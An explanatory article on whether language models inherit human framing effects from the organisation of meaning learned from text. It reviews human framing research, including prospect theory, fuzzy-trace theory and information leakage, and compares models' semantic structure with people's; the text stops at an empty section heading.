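# Human-like semantic representations and framing sensitivity in language models

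## What is the claim that models inherit human sensitivity to wording?

People often make different choices or judgments when the same facts are worded differently, which psychologists call a framing effect. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also change their answers with the wording. One explanation is that these models learn a human-like organisation of meaning from human text, and that this organisation is enough to bias a choice, whether or not the system has anything like feelings.

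### The disease problem

The standard demonstration in people is a question about an epidemic. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked university students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people. A group of 152 students read that Program A would save 200 people, and that Program B had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most of them (72%) chose Program A, the sure option.

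Another 155 students read the same story with the programs described differently. Under Program C, 400 people would die. Under Program D, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the sure option this time, and 78% chose the gamble.

If 200 of 600 people survive, 400 die, so C is the same option as A, and D is the same as B. The gambles also match the sure options on average, because a one-third chance of saving all 600 averages 200 saved, and a two-thirds chance that all 600 die averages 400 dead. Someone may reasonably prefer either the certain outcome or the gamble, but it is hard to defend switching from the certain outcome to the gamble when the outcomes are described as deaths instead of survivors. Tversky and Kahneman compare the case to two neighbouring mountains, whose relative height should not seem to reverse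 when the observer moves. They saw the same reversal of preference among university faculty and physicians.

The disease problem is an example of risky-choice framing, which describes a sure option and a gamble in terms of either what people keep or what they lose. The framing gap is a simple measure of the effect. It is the percentage of people choosing the safe option under gain wording minus the percentage choosing it under loss wording. In this case the gap is 72 − 22 = 50 percentage points, and a gap of zero would mean that the wording made no difference overall. Each student saw only one version, so the gap measures a difference between two groups and doesn't show which individuals would have switched. With a language model, a researcher can give the same system both versions many times, each time in a fresh session.

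Tversky and Kahneman explained framing effects with prospect theory, in which people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and weigh losses more than equal gains. Whether a language model should show anything similar depends on what it learns by predicting text.

### What a language model learns

A language model, in the definition that Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, is a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given "so long and thanks for", it returns a probability for each word that could follow: in their illustration 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", and a low value for "of". To produce text, the program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation. (Strictly speaking, models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

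The probabilities come from a neural network, a long calculation with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on over 15 trillion tokens of text. During training, the network computes probabilities for the next word in a stretch of real text, and a procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the word that actually came next would have had a higher probability. Nobody gives the network a dictionary or rules of grammar, but predicting well takes a lot of knowledge. For example, knowing that roses, dahlias, and peonies are all flowers helps in finishing "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by". The network also learns regularities in the text that few people would endorse on reflection. Jurafsky and Martin add that a model trained repeatedly on "The professor said that he" may come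 to associate professors with men.

A model with only this training is a base model. It continues text, and it can answer questions to the extent that answers tend to follow questions in its training data. For example, a likely continuation of "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" is "Charles", and then "Darwin". This is not a dependable way to get help, and Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the same textbook, warn against expecting too much from a model trained only for prediction. Developers therefore train it further on many thousands of requests paired with good answers, and usually also on human preferences, which makes the kinds of answers people prefer more likely. Instruction tuning, in the broad sense that covers both steps, turns a base model into the kind of assistant most people have used. This makes it harder to tell whether a chatbot inherited a framing effect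 from the original text, because the effect could also come from the later training.

### From word patterns to meaning

The distributional hypothesis, which linguists worked out in the 1950s, is the reason to expect prediction to produce human-like meaning. It holds that words people use in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives the linguist J. R. Firth's version as "You know a word by the company it keeps." Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the hypothesis with "ongchoi", a word that English took from Cantonese. A reader who has never seen the word, but finds it next to garlic, rice and salty sauces and remembers spinach and chard from similar sentences, will correctly guess that ongchoi is a leafy green.

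Counting nearby words gives the same result. Across all occurrences of "cherry" in Wikipedia, the words close by on either side include "pie" 442 times, "sugar" 25 times and "computer" twice. For "strawberry" the counts are 60, 19 and 0, and for "digital" they are 5, 4 and 1,670. Each word's counts form a list of numbers. The usual measure of similarity between two lists is their cosine, which is 1 when the counts have the same proportions and 0 when the words share no context words. On these three counts alone, cherry and strawberry have a cosine of 0.97, while cherry and digital have a cosine of 0.01.

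A list of this kind is a crude embedding. An embedding represents a word or text as a list of numbers, and words or texts with related meanings tend to have embeddings that are close together. Language models learn shorter, denser lists during training instead of storing tallies, but the same intuition applies.

One fixed list of numbers per word is not enough, since "mouse" can mean an animal or a device. A language model therefore passes its lists through a stack of layers, and each layer recalculates the numbers at every position using the surrounding words. The numbers at one layer and one position are called a hidden state, or activation. After some layers, the hidden state for "mouse" in a sentence about cheese differs from the one in a sentence about a cursor. Likewise, the hidden state at the end of an option about 200 people saved will differ from the one at the end of an option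 about 400 people dead, as expected when the inputs differ. The important questions for framing are whether this difference relates to good and bad, and whether it affects the answer.

Part of a word's meaning is how positive or negative it is. "Replica" and "forgery" both describe copies, but only "forgery" expresses disapproval. Psychologists call this part of meaning valence and have long measured it. On one set of ratings that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, "courageous" scores 8.0 and "heartbreak" 2.5. If pleasant and unpleasant words tend to appear near different words, a model that has learned which words occur together should also have learned something about their valence. The hypothesis is therefore relevant to the disease problem, whose two versions state the same facts but differ in whether they use the word "saved" or "die".

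The wider expectation concerns semantic structure, the pattern of similarities and differences among concepts that a person or a model has. People wrote the training text, and their sense of what is alike, and of what is welcome or dreadful, influenced which words they put together. A system that closely reproduces those combinations ought therefore to recover much of the pattern behind them. Careful statements of the hypothesis are weaker. The linguist Alessandro Lenci claimed in 2008 only that contexts may give evidence about some of a word's semantic properties, and *The power of context* (2026) adopts his formulation. Jurafsky and Martin also write of "some aspects of meaning", and they add that contact with the real world, or with images, can help build more powerful models. Researchers have to measure how much of the human pattern survives in text.

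### The claim in three links

*Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations*, a preprint about choices between immediate and delayed rewards, states the inheritance claim most directly. It reports that large sums of money lie closer to words about delay and the future in language models' embeddings. It interprets this closeness as how the presentation of a choice biases the model, and suggests that human biases may arise partly in the same way.

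For an argument of this kind to go through, three things have to be true:

1. Training on human text gives a model a human-like semantic structure.
2. Such a structure is sufficient to produce framing effects.
3. Framing effects in a model are therefore evidence that training gave it a human-like semantic structure.

The "therefore" makes this sound like a package, but each link can break while the other two hold.

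Perhaps text teaches models which topics belong together but distorts the human ordering of good and bad, so that models place "saved" and "lost" close together because both appear in disaster reports. It could still be true that any system with the human ordering would be open to framing, and that framing would be a good sign of that ordering. But language models would not have the ordering, so a researcher who tested them would find little or no framing gap and correctly conclude that they lack it.

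Alternatively, models may have human-like semantic structure, but that structure may not be enough to change their choices. In people, an unpleasant word may change a decision only in combination with another factor, such as a dislike of losses. A model without that additional factor could encode "die" as far worse than "saved", calculate that 200 survivors and 400 deaths are the same outcome, and pick the same program under both wordings. Framing effects could still be evidence of human-like structure, provided that they never occur without it.

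The inference can also fail even if its premises are true. A human-like structure may be enough to produce framing effects, but other things may produce them too. The model's training text may have included the disease problem, along with the percentages, so that the model reproduces the familiar pattern of answers. Instruction tuning may also have made some styles of answer more likely after some styles of question. In either case, the model would show a gap of 50 points, but the gap would not be evidence of how the model organises meaning, even if that organisation happened to be human-like.

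### Should wording affect a model at all?

Before there was much data, there were plausible reasons to expect that wording would affect a language model's choices, and plausible reasons to expect that it would not. Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023) describe both in *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* Long-standing theories attribute framing effects to loss aversion, the tendency of losses to affect people more than equal gains do. On this reasoning, a language model cannot be averse to losses, so wording should not affect its choices.

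The opposite expectation, that models inherit human sensitivity to wording, is based on how language and thought influence each other. Phrases about mortality, for example, may call up an aversion in people that leads to predictable responses, some of which they write down. If the pairing of phrase and response is regular enough, a model can learn it from text without feeling the aversion. Suri and colleagues noted that if linguistic patterns are enough to produce such effects in a model, they may also be part of the cause in people.

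In their test, GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, rated a medicine 5 out of 7 in all 11 trials that mentioned the 70 of 100 patients who improved, and 4 in all 11 trials that mentioned the 30 who did not. People's ratings averaged 5.2 and 4.6. GPT-3.5 is now a historical system, but *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Gernand, 2026) found framing gaps of 27 to 79 points in six later models.

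The simple argument that models lack feelings and therefore lack framing effects predicts the wrong behaviour, but this does not establish the argument from language. The medicine question tests attribute framing, in which one property of a thing is described positively or negatively, and involves no choice between risks. The human participants imagined being the doctor, but Suri and colleagues had to ask GPT-3.5 how a hypothetical doctor would rate the medicine, because it otherwise replied that it could not imagine being one. A model that had only learned how doctors respond to such descriptions would give two different ratings for that reason alone. Eleven identical answers to one prompt also provide little more evidence than a single answer.

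The researchers left out the disease problem because it, and discussions of how people respond to it, are probably prominent in the training text. Answers to well-known problems can also be unstable, as they were for the Linda problem. Most people judge that Linda, a woman with a history of activism, is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. ChatGPT consistently made the same mistake in early tests. Suri described this on social media, and the next day ChatGPT got it right. The researchers guess that training on human feedback may have caused the change, and it is unlikely that the model's whole organisation of meaning changed overnight.

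Suri and colleagues leave the interpretation open. Linguistic patterns may drive these effects in models and, in part, in people. They cite as a hint of this that framing effects in people seem to disappear in a foreign language. The usual explanation is emotional distance, but weaker verbal associations would also explain it. Alternatively, linguistic patterns alone may produce the effects in models, while in people words only trigger the emotional and mental processes that bias the decision. A third possibility is that models build abstract concepts from patterns in text, similar to the concepts behind the human effects. A model could have given the ratings 5 and 4 either because it had learned which ratings tend to follow which phrases or because it had formed something like a concept of loss.

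## Why does wording change people's choices?

Psychologists disagree about what causes framing effects in people, and their explanations rely on word meaning to different degrees. The more an explanation depends on other factors, such as how people value amounts, what they infer about a speaker, or how they feel, the weaker the case that a human-like organisation of meaning is enough to make a language model sensitive to framing.

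### How large is the effect?

The 50-point gap in the original disease problem is larger than most later results. *The Influence of Framing on Risky Decisions* (Kühberger, 1998) combined 136 papers with nearly 30,000 participants and found an average effect of about 0.31 standard deviations, which corresponds to a framing gap of about 14 percentage points if choices split roughly evenly overall. *A Meta-Analytic Re-Appraisal of the Framing Effect* (Steiger and Kühberger, 2018) reanalyzed the same data using only the statistically significant results and correcting for journals' tendency to publish them. It estimated an effect of 0.52, or about 23 points. That may be too high as an average over all versions of the task, because designs with large effects are more likely to give significant results.

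The size of the effect also varies across studies of the disease problem itself. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, gave the problem to more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found an effect size of about 0.6, or roughly 27 percentage points. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, used a slightly modified version and found a gap of only 16 points, with 71% choosing the sure option under gain wording and 55% under loss wording. Their participants read both versions one after the other, so they could notice that the two were equivalent, and the figures cover only the 53% who passed a fairly hard comprehension question.

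So there is no single human gap to compare a language model's with. A gap of 20 or 30 points would be ordinary for people, but the largest gap Gernand found in a language model, 79 points, is well above any in these studies.

### A curved scale of value

Prospect theory explains the reversal by how people value amounts. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, divide a choice into two phases. In the framing phase, a person forms a picture of the options, including a reference point that separates gains from losses. In the valuation phase, the person assigns a value to each option and picks the higher one. With the typical numbers that they estimated, an outcome x has this value:

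- v(x) = x^0.88 if x is a gain
- v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 if x is a loss

The exponent of 0.88 makes each additional unit count for slightly less than the one before it, which Tversky and Kahneman call diminishing sensitivity. The factor of 2.25 is the strength of loss aversion. The full theory also adjusts the probabilities, but the disease problem already comes out as expected without that step:

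| Option | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 200 saved for certain | 200^0.88 | 106 |
| One-third chance that 600 are saved | 1/3 × 600^0.88 | 93 |
| 400 die for certain | −2.25 × 400^0.88 | −439 |
| Two-thirds chance that 600 die | 2/3 × −2.25 × 600^0.88 | −418 |

Under gain wording, the sure option scores higher than the gamble, 106 to 93. Saving 600 people is only about 2.6 times as valuable on this scale as saving 200, so a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth less than saving 200 for certain. Under loss wording, the gamble scores higher, −418 to −439. The same curve makes 600 deaths less than one and a half times as bad as 400, so a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths looks better than 400 deaths for certain.

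Loss aversion does not affect which option the person prefers in this example. The factor of 2.25 multiplies the values of both options in the loss version. Without it, the sure option would be worth −195 and the gamble −186, so the person would still prefer the gamble. If the exponent were 1, the two options would tie under both wordings, however strongly the person disliked losses. This weakens the argument that a language model should be immune to framing because it cannot be averse to losses. According to prospect theory, the model would only need to treat amounts as if they had diminishing value to be sensitive to framing.

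Loss aversion does matter when the same gamble can bring a gain or a loss. Participants in the 1992 study wanted a possible gain of about $61 to accept an even chance of losing $25, and about $202 to accept an even chance of losing $100. These amounts show how people weigh losses against gains. Someone could know exactly how the word "loss" relates to "gain", "defeat" and "grief" without weighing lost dollars against gained dollars in any particular ratio.

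Wording affects choices through the framing phase. "200 people will be saved" suggests a starting point at which everyone dies, and "400 people will die" suggests one at which everyone lives. A human-like semantic structure might explain why a reader adopts these different starting points, but it doesn't supply the curve that turns them into different choices. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that no formal theory of framing was available, so their equations don't cover the part of the process closest to language.

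The numbers come from 25 graduate students who chose between gambles and sure amounts of money in three one-hour sessions, so applying them to human lives illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure it. The students' choices at small probabilities support a firmer prediction. When the chance of a gain was 50% or more, 88% of choices were cautious, and when the chance of a loss was that high, 87% were risk-seeking. With chances of 10% or less, the pattern reversed, and 78% of choices were risk-seeking for gains and 80% were cautious for losses. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to people giving small probabilities too much weight. If a language model's framing gap has the same cause, it should also reverse at low probabilities. There is no reason to expect that reversal from a model that has merely learned to pick the certain option after the word "saved".

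### Pleasant and unpleasant associations

Attribute framing has a simpler explanation that doesn't require a scale of gains and losses. In *How Consumers Are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information*, Levin and Gaeth (1988) asked consumers to rate several qualities of ground beef. People who saw the label "75% lean" rated it more favourably than people who saw "25% fat". The difference shrank when consumers tasted the meat.

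The proposed explanation is that "lean" brings good things to mind and "fat" brings bad ones, and that these associations affect people's judgment. Levin (1987), in *Associative effects of information framing*, had already found that people had more favourable associations with buying beef when the description gave the percentage of lean, and he suggested that the label affects the decision through these associations. Levin and Gaeth explain the tasting result by adding that people average the different pieces of information they have. The label is only one of these, and it has less influence when people get better evidence from tasting the beef.

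This account requires the fewest assumptions beyond semantic structure. If a text-trained system has learned that "lean" is a pleasant word in this context, and if its judgments draw on the valence of the words it reads, it should rate beef described as "lean" higher. The second condition is still an assumption, because a person or system can know that a word is pleasant without treating that as evidence about the meat.

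People's choices don't always follow the associations a word carries. Braun, Gaeth and Levin (1997), in *Framing Effects with Differential Impact*, gave consumers a taste test and chocolate in a realistic package labeled either "20% fat" or "80% fat-free". Only women showed a framing effect, and fat content was particularly important to them. The men presumably knew just as well which label sounded healthier. An association therefore seems to matter when the person already cares about the attribute, and a map of word meanings doesn't show whether they do.

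It is less clear how the account would extend to the disease problem. *All Frames Are Not Created Equal* (Levin, Schneider and Gaeth, 1998) treats attribute framing and risky-choice framing as different types of effect, although it relates both to whether people encode information as positive or negative. Both options in the disease problem have the same frame, so if "saved" just sounded pleasant, it would make both more appealing. To produce a preference, the wording has to make one option sound better than the other.

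### Some saved, or perhaps none

Fuzzy-trace theory, developed by the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd, explains how wording could change people's choices. It holds that people store both exact details and a rough meaning, or gist, and tend to base decisions on the simplest gist that separates the options. In the gain version of the disease problem, the gist is a choice between saving some people and taking a gamble that saves either some or none. Both options include saving some people, but only the gamble might save nobody. Since saving some people is better than saving none, people take the sure option.

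With loss wording, the sure option means that some people die, and the gamble means that either some die or none do. The gamble now offers the attractive possibility that nobody dies, so people choose it. This explanation needs only the distinction between "some" and "none" and the belief that saving lives is good, and doesn't use the curve from prospect theory.

Reyna and Brainerd (1991), in *Fuzzy-Trace Theory and Framing Effects in Choice*, tested the idea by removing part of the gamble's description. In the gain version they removed the mention of a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, leaving only a one-third chance of saving 600. In the loss version they removed the mention of a chance that nobody would die. Prospect theory predicts that the framing effect will survive, because an outcome of zero adds nothing to a gamble's value and the comparison remains 106 against 93. Fuzzy-trace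 theory predicts no clear preference in the gain version, because both options now have the gist "some saved". The framing effect disappeared. It grew when they instead kept the zero part and removed the other one.

This is strong evidence against the curve as the whole explanation. It also makes fuzzy-trace theory the account most favourable to the claim that models inherit risky-choice framing from human meaning. A model could learn the contrast between "some" and "none", and the valence of "saved" and "die", from text. It would still have to ignore what the options share and choose based on the remaining contrast. A model that calculated expected numbers instead would not be affected by the framing. The two theories predict different results for the cut version of the problem, so it is a useful test of a language model.

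The effect might have vanished in this test because readers filled in missing information differently, and not because they compared gists. In the usual disease problem, the gamble's description is complete, while the sure option mentions only the people who live or only those who die. Removing the zero part of the gamble makes both descriptions incomplete.

### "At least 200"

Several researchers attribute framing effects to this incompleteness. A reader told that the sure option will save 200 people may take this to mean at least 200, which would make the option better than the gamble. "400 people will die" may likewise mean at least 400, which would make the sure option worse. On this reading, people who switch are responding sensibly to two different options.

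Kühberger found early evidence for this view in 1995. McKenzie and colleagues report that when he described the sure option in full, for instance as 200 people saved and 400 people not saved, the framing effect disappeared. This result doesn't decide between the theories, because fuzzy-trace theory also predicts it. The full description rules out "at least 200", but it also adds people who are not saved to the gist of the sure option.

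In 2014, David Mandel tried a smaller change, adding the word "exactly" before the numbers. His study closest to the original had about 38 people in each condition. With the usual wording, 58% chose the sure option when it was described as saving 200 people and 26% when it was described as letting 400 die, a gap of 32 points. With "exactly" added, the figures were 59% and 43%, a gap of 16 points. In another of his experiments, people who said they had read the number as a minimum showed the framing effect, while those who had read it as an exact value did not.

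The reduction in the first of these studies was not statistically significant, and it did not hold up in a larger sample. The behavioural scientists Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated Mandel's procedure with about 98 people in each condition and found a strong framing effect despite the word "exactly". They also reported results from a colleague who used that wording in his classes: across two years and 250 students, 63% chose to save 200 for certain and only 25% chose to let 400 die. This 38-point gap is larger than the one that Mandel found without the word. (The replication appeared before the official publication date of Mandel's paper, because it was based on an advance copy.)

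In *Framing Effects Are Robust to Linguistic Disambiguation*, Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016) taught participants what the missing parts of each option meant, gave them examples and quizzed them. Those who understood that saving 200 meant losing the other 400 still showed robust framing effects. This also answers much of the objection to the experiments with cut gambles. McKenzie and colleagues point out that "at least" is an implausible reading when the problem is about gambling for money, where framing effects also occur. Some people probably do read the number as a minimum, but the effect doesn't depend on that reading.

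A language model could learn the "at least" reading from text, since people often use numbers that way. If so, its framing gap should disappear when the prompt says "exactly". The gap would then come from a convention about numbers, and might have nothing to do with how the model arranges concepts such as life, death and loss.

### What a choice of words gives away

Another linguistic explanation is that speakers rarely choose between equivalent descriptions at random, so their choice gives listeners information. For example, people are more likely to call a four-ounce cup holding two ounces of water "half empty" if it was full before, and "half full" if it was empty before. A listener who hears "half empty" can reasonably guess that some of the water is gone, even though both descriptions are true of the same cups.

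In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) call two descriptions information equivalent only if a listener can learn nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. If a doctor mentions a treatment's 85% survival rate instead of its 15% death rate, that choice may suggest that the treatment does well compared with the alternatives. It would then be reasonable for a patient to treat the wording as evidence and rate the treatment more highly.

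Sher and McKenzie used an existing framing problem to test how speakers choose their wording. In an earlier study, people playing research supervisors gave more money to a team described as having 30 successes in 50 projects than to one described as having 20 failures in 50. Sher and McKenzie asked participants to describe such a team to a manager, after some had read that its members and achievements were very impressive and others that they were very unimpressive. Participants were more likely to mention successes when they had read that the team was impressive. The supervisors who gave more money after hearing about successes were therefore responding to a cue that is informative in ordinary conversation, although the researchers in that experiment had assigned the wording at random.

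For the explanation to work, listeners must also draw the inference, and it must change their judgment. Two experiments in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects* (Leong, McKenzie and colleagues, 2017) suggest that such inferences contribute to the effect. In a later experiment by McKenzie and colleagues, people rated beef as leaner, relative to other beef on the market, when the label said "85% lean" than when it said "15% fat". Although they saw both labels, 45% of them gave the two different ratings. After seeing the labels side by side, only 15% changed their answers.

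Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, studied differences between individuals. The sentence "Girls are just as good as boys at math" states that the groups are equal, but it uses boys as the standard. In their first experiment, 597 adults read a report containing either sentences like this one or the same sentences with the groups reversed, and then said which group had more natural skill. Among people who said something in the report other than these sentences had most influenced their answer, 77% chose boys when boys were the standard and 35% did when girls were. A separate test measured how well participants could infer a writer's beliefs from similar sentences about invented groups. Participants who had chosen the standard group averaged 80% on this test, and the others averaged 70%. This is only a correlation, and the sentences are very different from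 "lean" and "fat". Still, the pleasantness of the words alone can't explain the result, because both versions contain the same words.

Information leakage is a serious problem for reading framing effects as signs of shared semantic structure. Text contains many examples of when speakers say "half empty" or mention failures. A system trained on it could give human-like answers because it has learned what such choices usually imply, without the word "fat" directly affecting its judgment. A prompt could test this by stating that a coin toss decided the wording. The choice of words would then carry no information, so a system that was using it as evidence should stop shifting its ratings. If the shift came from association, the coin toss should make little difference.

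The account is much less secure for the disease problem. McKenzie and colleagues concede that nobody has shown the pattern it requires for risky choices. Both options are described in the same frame, so one would have to explain why a speaker who talks about saved lives gives the listener a reason to prefer the certain option over the risky one.

They instead defend people who switch by arguing that many have no settled preference to begin with. Someone may value a hat at between $10 and $20 without having an exact price in mind. Similarly, a person may find neither the certain outcome nor the gamble better, and may still find neither better after one improves slightly. A small influence from wording can then determine the choice without making it a mistake. This also limits what a framing gap in the disease problem can show about a language model. The two options save the same number of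 people on average, so even a weak association may be enough to change the answer, and the size of the gap is a poor guide to the association's strength.

### Emotion

The emotional explanation is the hardest to apply to a system trained only on text. De Martino and colleagues (2006), in *Frames, Biases, and Rational Decision-Making in the Human Brain*, scanned 20 people while they chose between a sure amount and a gamble. On a typical trial, a participant received £50, and the sure option was described as either keeping £20 or losing £30. People gambled on about 43% of trials with "keep" and 62% with "lose". The amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, was more active when people chose in line with the frame. The researchers concluded that an emotional response drives the effect.

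Brain activity that accompanies a choice need not cause it. In *Framing Effect Following Bilateral Amygdala Lesion*, Talmi and colleagues (2010) tested two patients with a rare disease that had destroyed the amygdala on both sides, and both showed a normal framing effect. This makes it doubtful that the effect needs the amygdala, although there were only two patients and the disease may have made their brains develop unusually. In *Reason's Enemy Is Not Emotion*, Li and colleagues (2017) used a similar task with 143 people. When people followed the frame, their brain activity looked more like low mental engagement than like emotion, which fits better with people relying on a quick gist.

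The other main evidence is that framing effects seem to disappear in a foreign language, which Keysar, Hayakawa and An (2012) reported in *The Foreign-Language Effect* and attributed to emotional distance. Later results are mixed. Costa and colleagues (2014) also found weaker framing effects in a foreign language in *Piensa Twice*. But in *Language Switching—but Not Foreign Language Use Per Se—Reduces the Framing Effect*, Oganian, Korn and Heekeren (2016) ran two experiments with over 1,500 participants and found a strong effect in the foreign language, regardless of how well people spoke it. The effect was weaker when people switched languages just before the problem, which may have made them pay closer attention. Because these results are inconsistent, they are weak support for the idea that emotion causes framing effects in people, and for the idea that verbal associations do.

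Several of these mechanisms may operate together. *The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) reviews the wider literature and describes cognitive, social and emotional causes. Association and information leakage have good support for attribute framing, while experiments that removed parts of the gamble's description favour fuzzy-trace theory for the disease problem. Psychologists developed all these accounts for people, so the predictions in the table's last column are inferences from what each account requires.

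| Account | What it requires | Prediction for a system that has learned only from text |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | A reference point set by the wording, and diminishing value for larger gains and losses | No gap from word meanings alone. If it has also learned the human pattern of valuing amounts and chances, a gap that changes direction at low probabilities |
| Association | Words with valence, and judgments that draw on that valence | Better ratings under positive labels, with a smaller difference when other evidence is available |
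| Fuzzy-trace theory | A contrast between "some" and "none", a view of which is better, and a choice based on that contrast | A gap in the disease problem that disappears when the zero part of the gamble is missing |
| "At least" reading | A habit of reading stated numbers as minimums | A gap that disappears when the prompt says "exactly" |
| Information leakage | Knowledge of when speakers choose each description, and use of that knowledge as evidence | Human-like ratings for attributes that stop shifting when chance decides the wording; no clear prediction for the disease problem |
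| Emotion | An emotional reaction to the wording | No gap, unless the system has learned to copy the choices that emotional people describe |

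## How closely does the semantic structure of language models match that of people?

Language models' judgments closely match people's on which words are positive or negative, and match fairly well on which everyday objects are alike. The match is weaker for how things feel, how people handle them, slang, idioms and fine differences within a category. Most of this evidence comes from models' answers to questions, so it is less clear whether a model uses the same structure internally when it processes a framed choice.

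Researchers use "semantic representation" for three different things:

- Answers to questions about meaning, such as which of two animals is more like a third, or how pleasant a word is on a scale from 1 to 9.
- Output embeddings, which a text-embedding model returns for a word or passage. These often come from a different model than the one that answers questions.
- Hidden states, which only someone with access to the model's parameters can inspect.

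The claim that models inherit human sensitivity to wording is mainly about hidden states, because a model computes its choice from them. But a model's answers are much easier to collect, and psychologists also collect answers from people.

### Comparing two organisations of meaning

People find it hard to rate how similar a lion and a banjo are on a scale from 1 to 7, so psychologists often show them three things and ask for the odd one out. If someone sees a lion, a tiger and a banjo and picks the banjo, this counts as evidence that the lion and the tiger are alike. The similarity of a pair is the share of questions containing both items in which people pick the third. The third item provides context, so people would group a lion with a goldfish if the third item were a banjo, but probably not if it were a tiger.

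A standard collection for this task is the THINGS database of 1,854 everyday objects, which can form about 1.06 billion triplets. That is too many to ask people about, so researchers collect answers for a small sample. A program then gives each object a short list of numbers, chosen so that objects people leave together have similar lists. These lists also predict the answers to triplets outside the sample.

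The other common method is to have people or models rate each word on several scales, such as how good or bad it is, how exciting it is, and how strongly they experience it through smell. Each word's scores form a list, and the distance between two lists shows how differently the person or model rated the two words.

The lists from two systems usually can't be compared number by number. A person's ratings might fill seven scales, while a hidden state may contain thousands of unlabeled numbers. Representational similarity analysis avoids this problem by comparing only the pattern of distances between items. Researchers make a table of the dissimilarities between all pairs of items for each system, then correlate the two tables.

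Suppose people rate how different four concepts are, from 0 for identical to 10 for completely different (the numbers in this example are invented):

| People | medicine | vaccine | poison | virus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| medicine | 0 | 2 | 8 | 9 |
| vaccine | 2 | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| poison | 8 | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| virus | 9 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

For a model, the dissimilarity could be 1 minus the cosine between the hidden states for two words:

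| Model | medicine | vaccine | poison | virus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| medicine | 0 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| vaccine | 0.15 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| poison | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.40 |
| virus | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0 |

Each table contains every pair twice, so there are only six dissimilarities to compare. The two scales have different units, but ranking the pairs from most to least similar removes that difference:

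| Pair | Rank for people | Rank for the model | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| medicine, vaccine | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| poison, virus | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| vaccine, virus | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| vaccine, poison | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| medicine, poison | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| medicine, virus | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 8. With n pairs, the Spearman rank correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1)), which here is 1 − 48/210, or about 0.77. A value of 1 would mean the model ranks all pairs as people do, and 0 would mean the rankings are unrelated.

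In a real study, a correlation of 0.77 would be a strong match, but the invented model makes an error that could matter for framing. People place "virus" closest to "poison", another harmful thing, while the model places it closest to "vaccine", which is good but tends to appear in the same texts. A high overall correlation can therefore hide errors about whether things are good or bad, especially if most of the items are neutral objects.

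### Everyday objects

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) made the largest comparison of this kind in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*. They collected about 4.7 million odd-one-out answers each from GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, a Google model that also processes images. An earlier study had collected the same number from 12,340 people online.

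Du and colleagues summarised each set of answers with 66 dimensions, most of which were easy to label, such as "animal-related" or "food-related". 31 of GPT-3.5's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension. This overlap is real, but the threshold is low, since two dimensions that correlate at 0.4 share only 16% of their variance.

People had dimensions for visual properties (red, white, black and tubular) that the models lacked, while GPT-3.5 made finer distinctions between categories, separating frozen treats from hot drinks and livestock from wild animals. Part of this difference comes from the test, because people and Gemini saw pictures while GPT-3.5 read short definitions, and a definition of a fire engine may not mention that it is red. When the researchers described the individual pictures to a language model, its answers became more like people's.

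These results describe two models that are now old. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) tested 77 openly available models, with 100 million to 42 billion parameters, to find out which features of a model predict a human-like arrangement of concepts. Each model answered 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more similar to a third, using 128 of the THINGS objects. The researchers turned the answers into a map of the objects, rotated and scaled it to fit the human map as well as possible, and measured how much of the human map it explained.

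Larger models gave more human-like answers (a correlation of 0.45 with the number of parameters), as did models trained on more text (0.33). Neither was a significant predictor once the analysis included the other factors. The strongest predictor was instruction tuning. In the few model families where the researchers could compare successive stages, training on example answers and training on human preferences both seemed to bring the models' semantic structure closer to people's.

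If the match appears only after instruction tuning, that counts against the claim that models get a human-like structure simply from human text. But base models may also just be worse at taking the test. They received the same question with "Answer:" added at the end, and a base model can continue that text without comparing the items. Models' scores on an instruction-following benchmark correlated at 0.68 with how human-like their maps were, which fits this explanation.

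FastText, an older and much simpler system, learns one fixed embedding per word from text. It has no instruction tuning and can't answer questions, so Studdiford and colleagues used its embeddings directly. These matched the human map notably well, which is a reason to think that text is enough to learn a good part of the structure. Several open models with lower benchmark scores had more human-like maps than OpenAI's much more capable GPT-5.4, so being better at tasks evidently doesn't always mean organising concepts more as people do.

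### Senses, movement and social life

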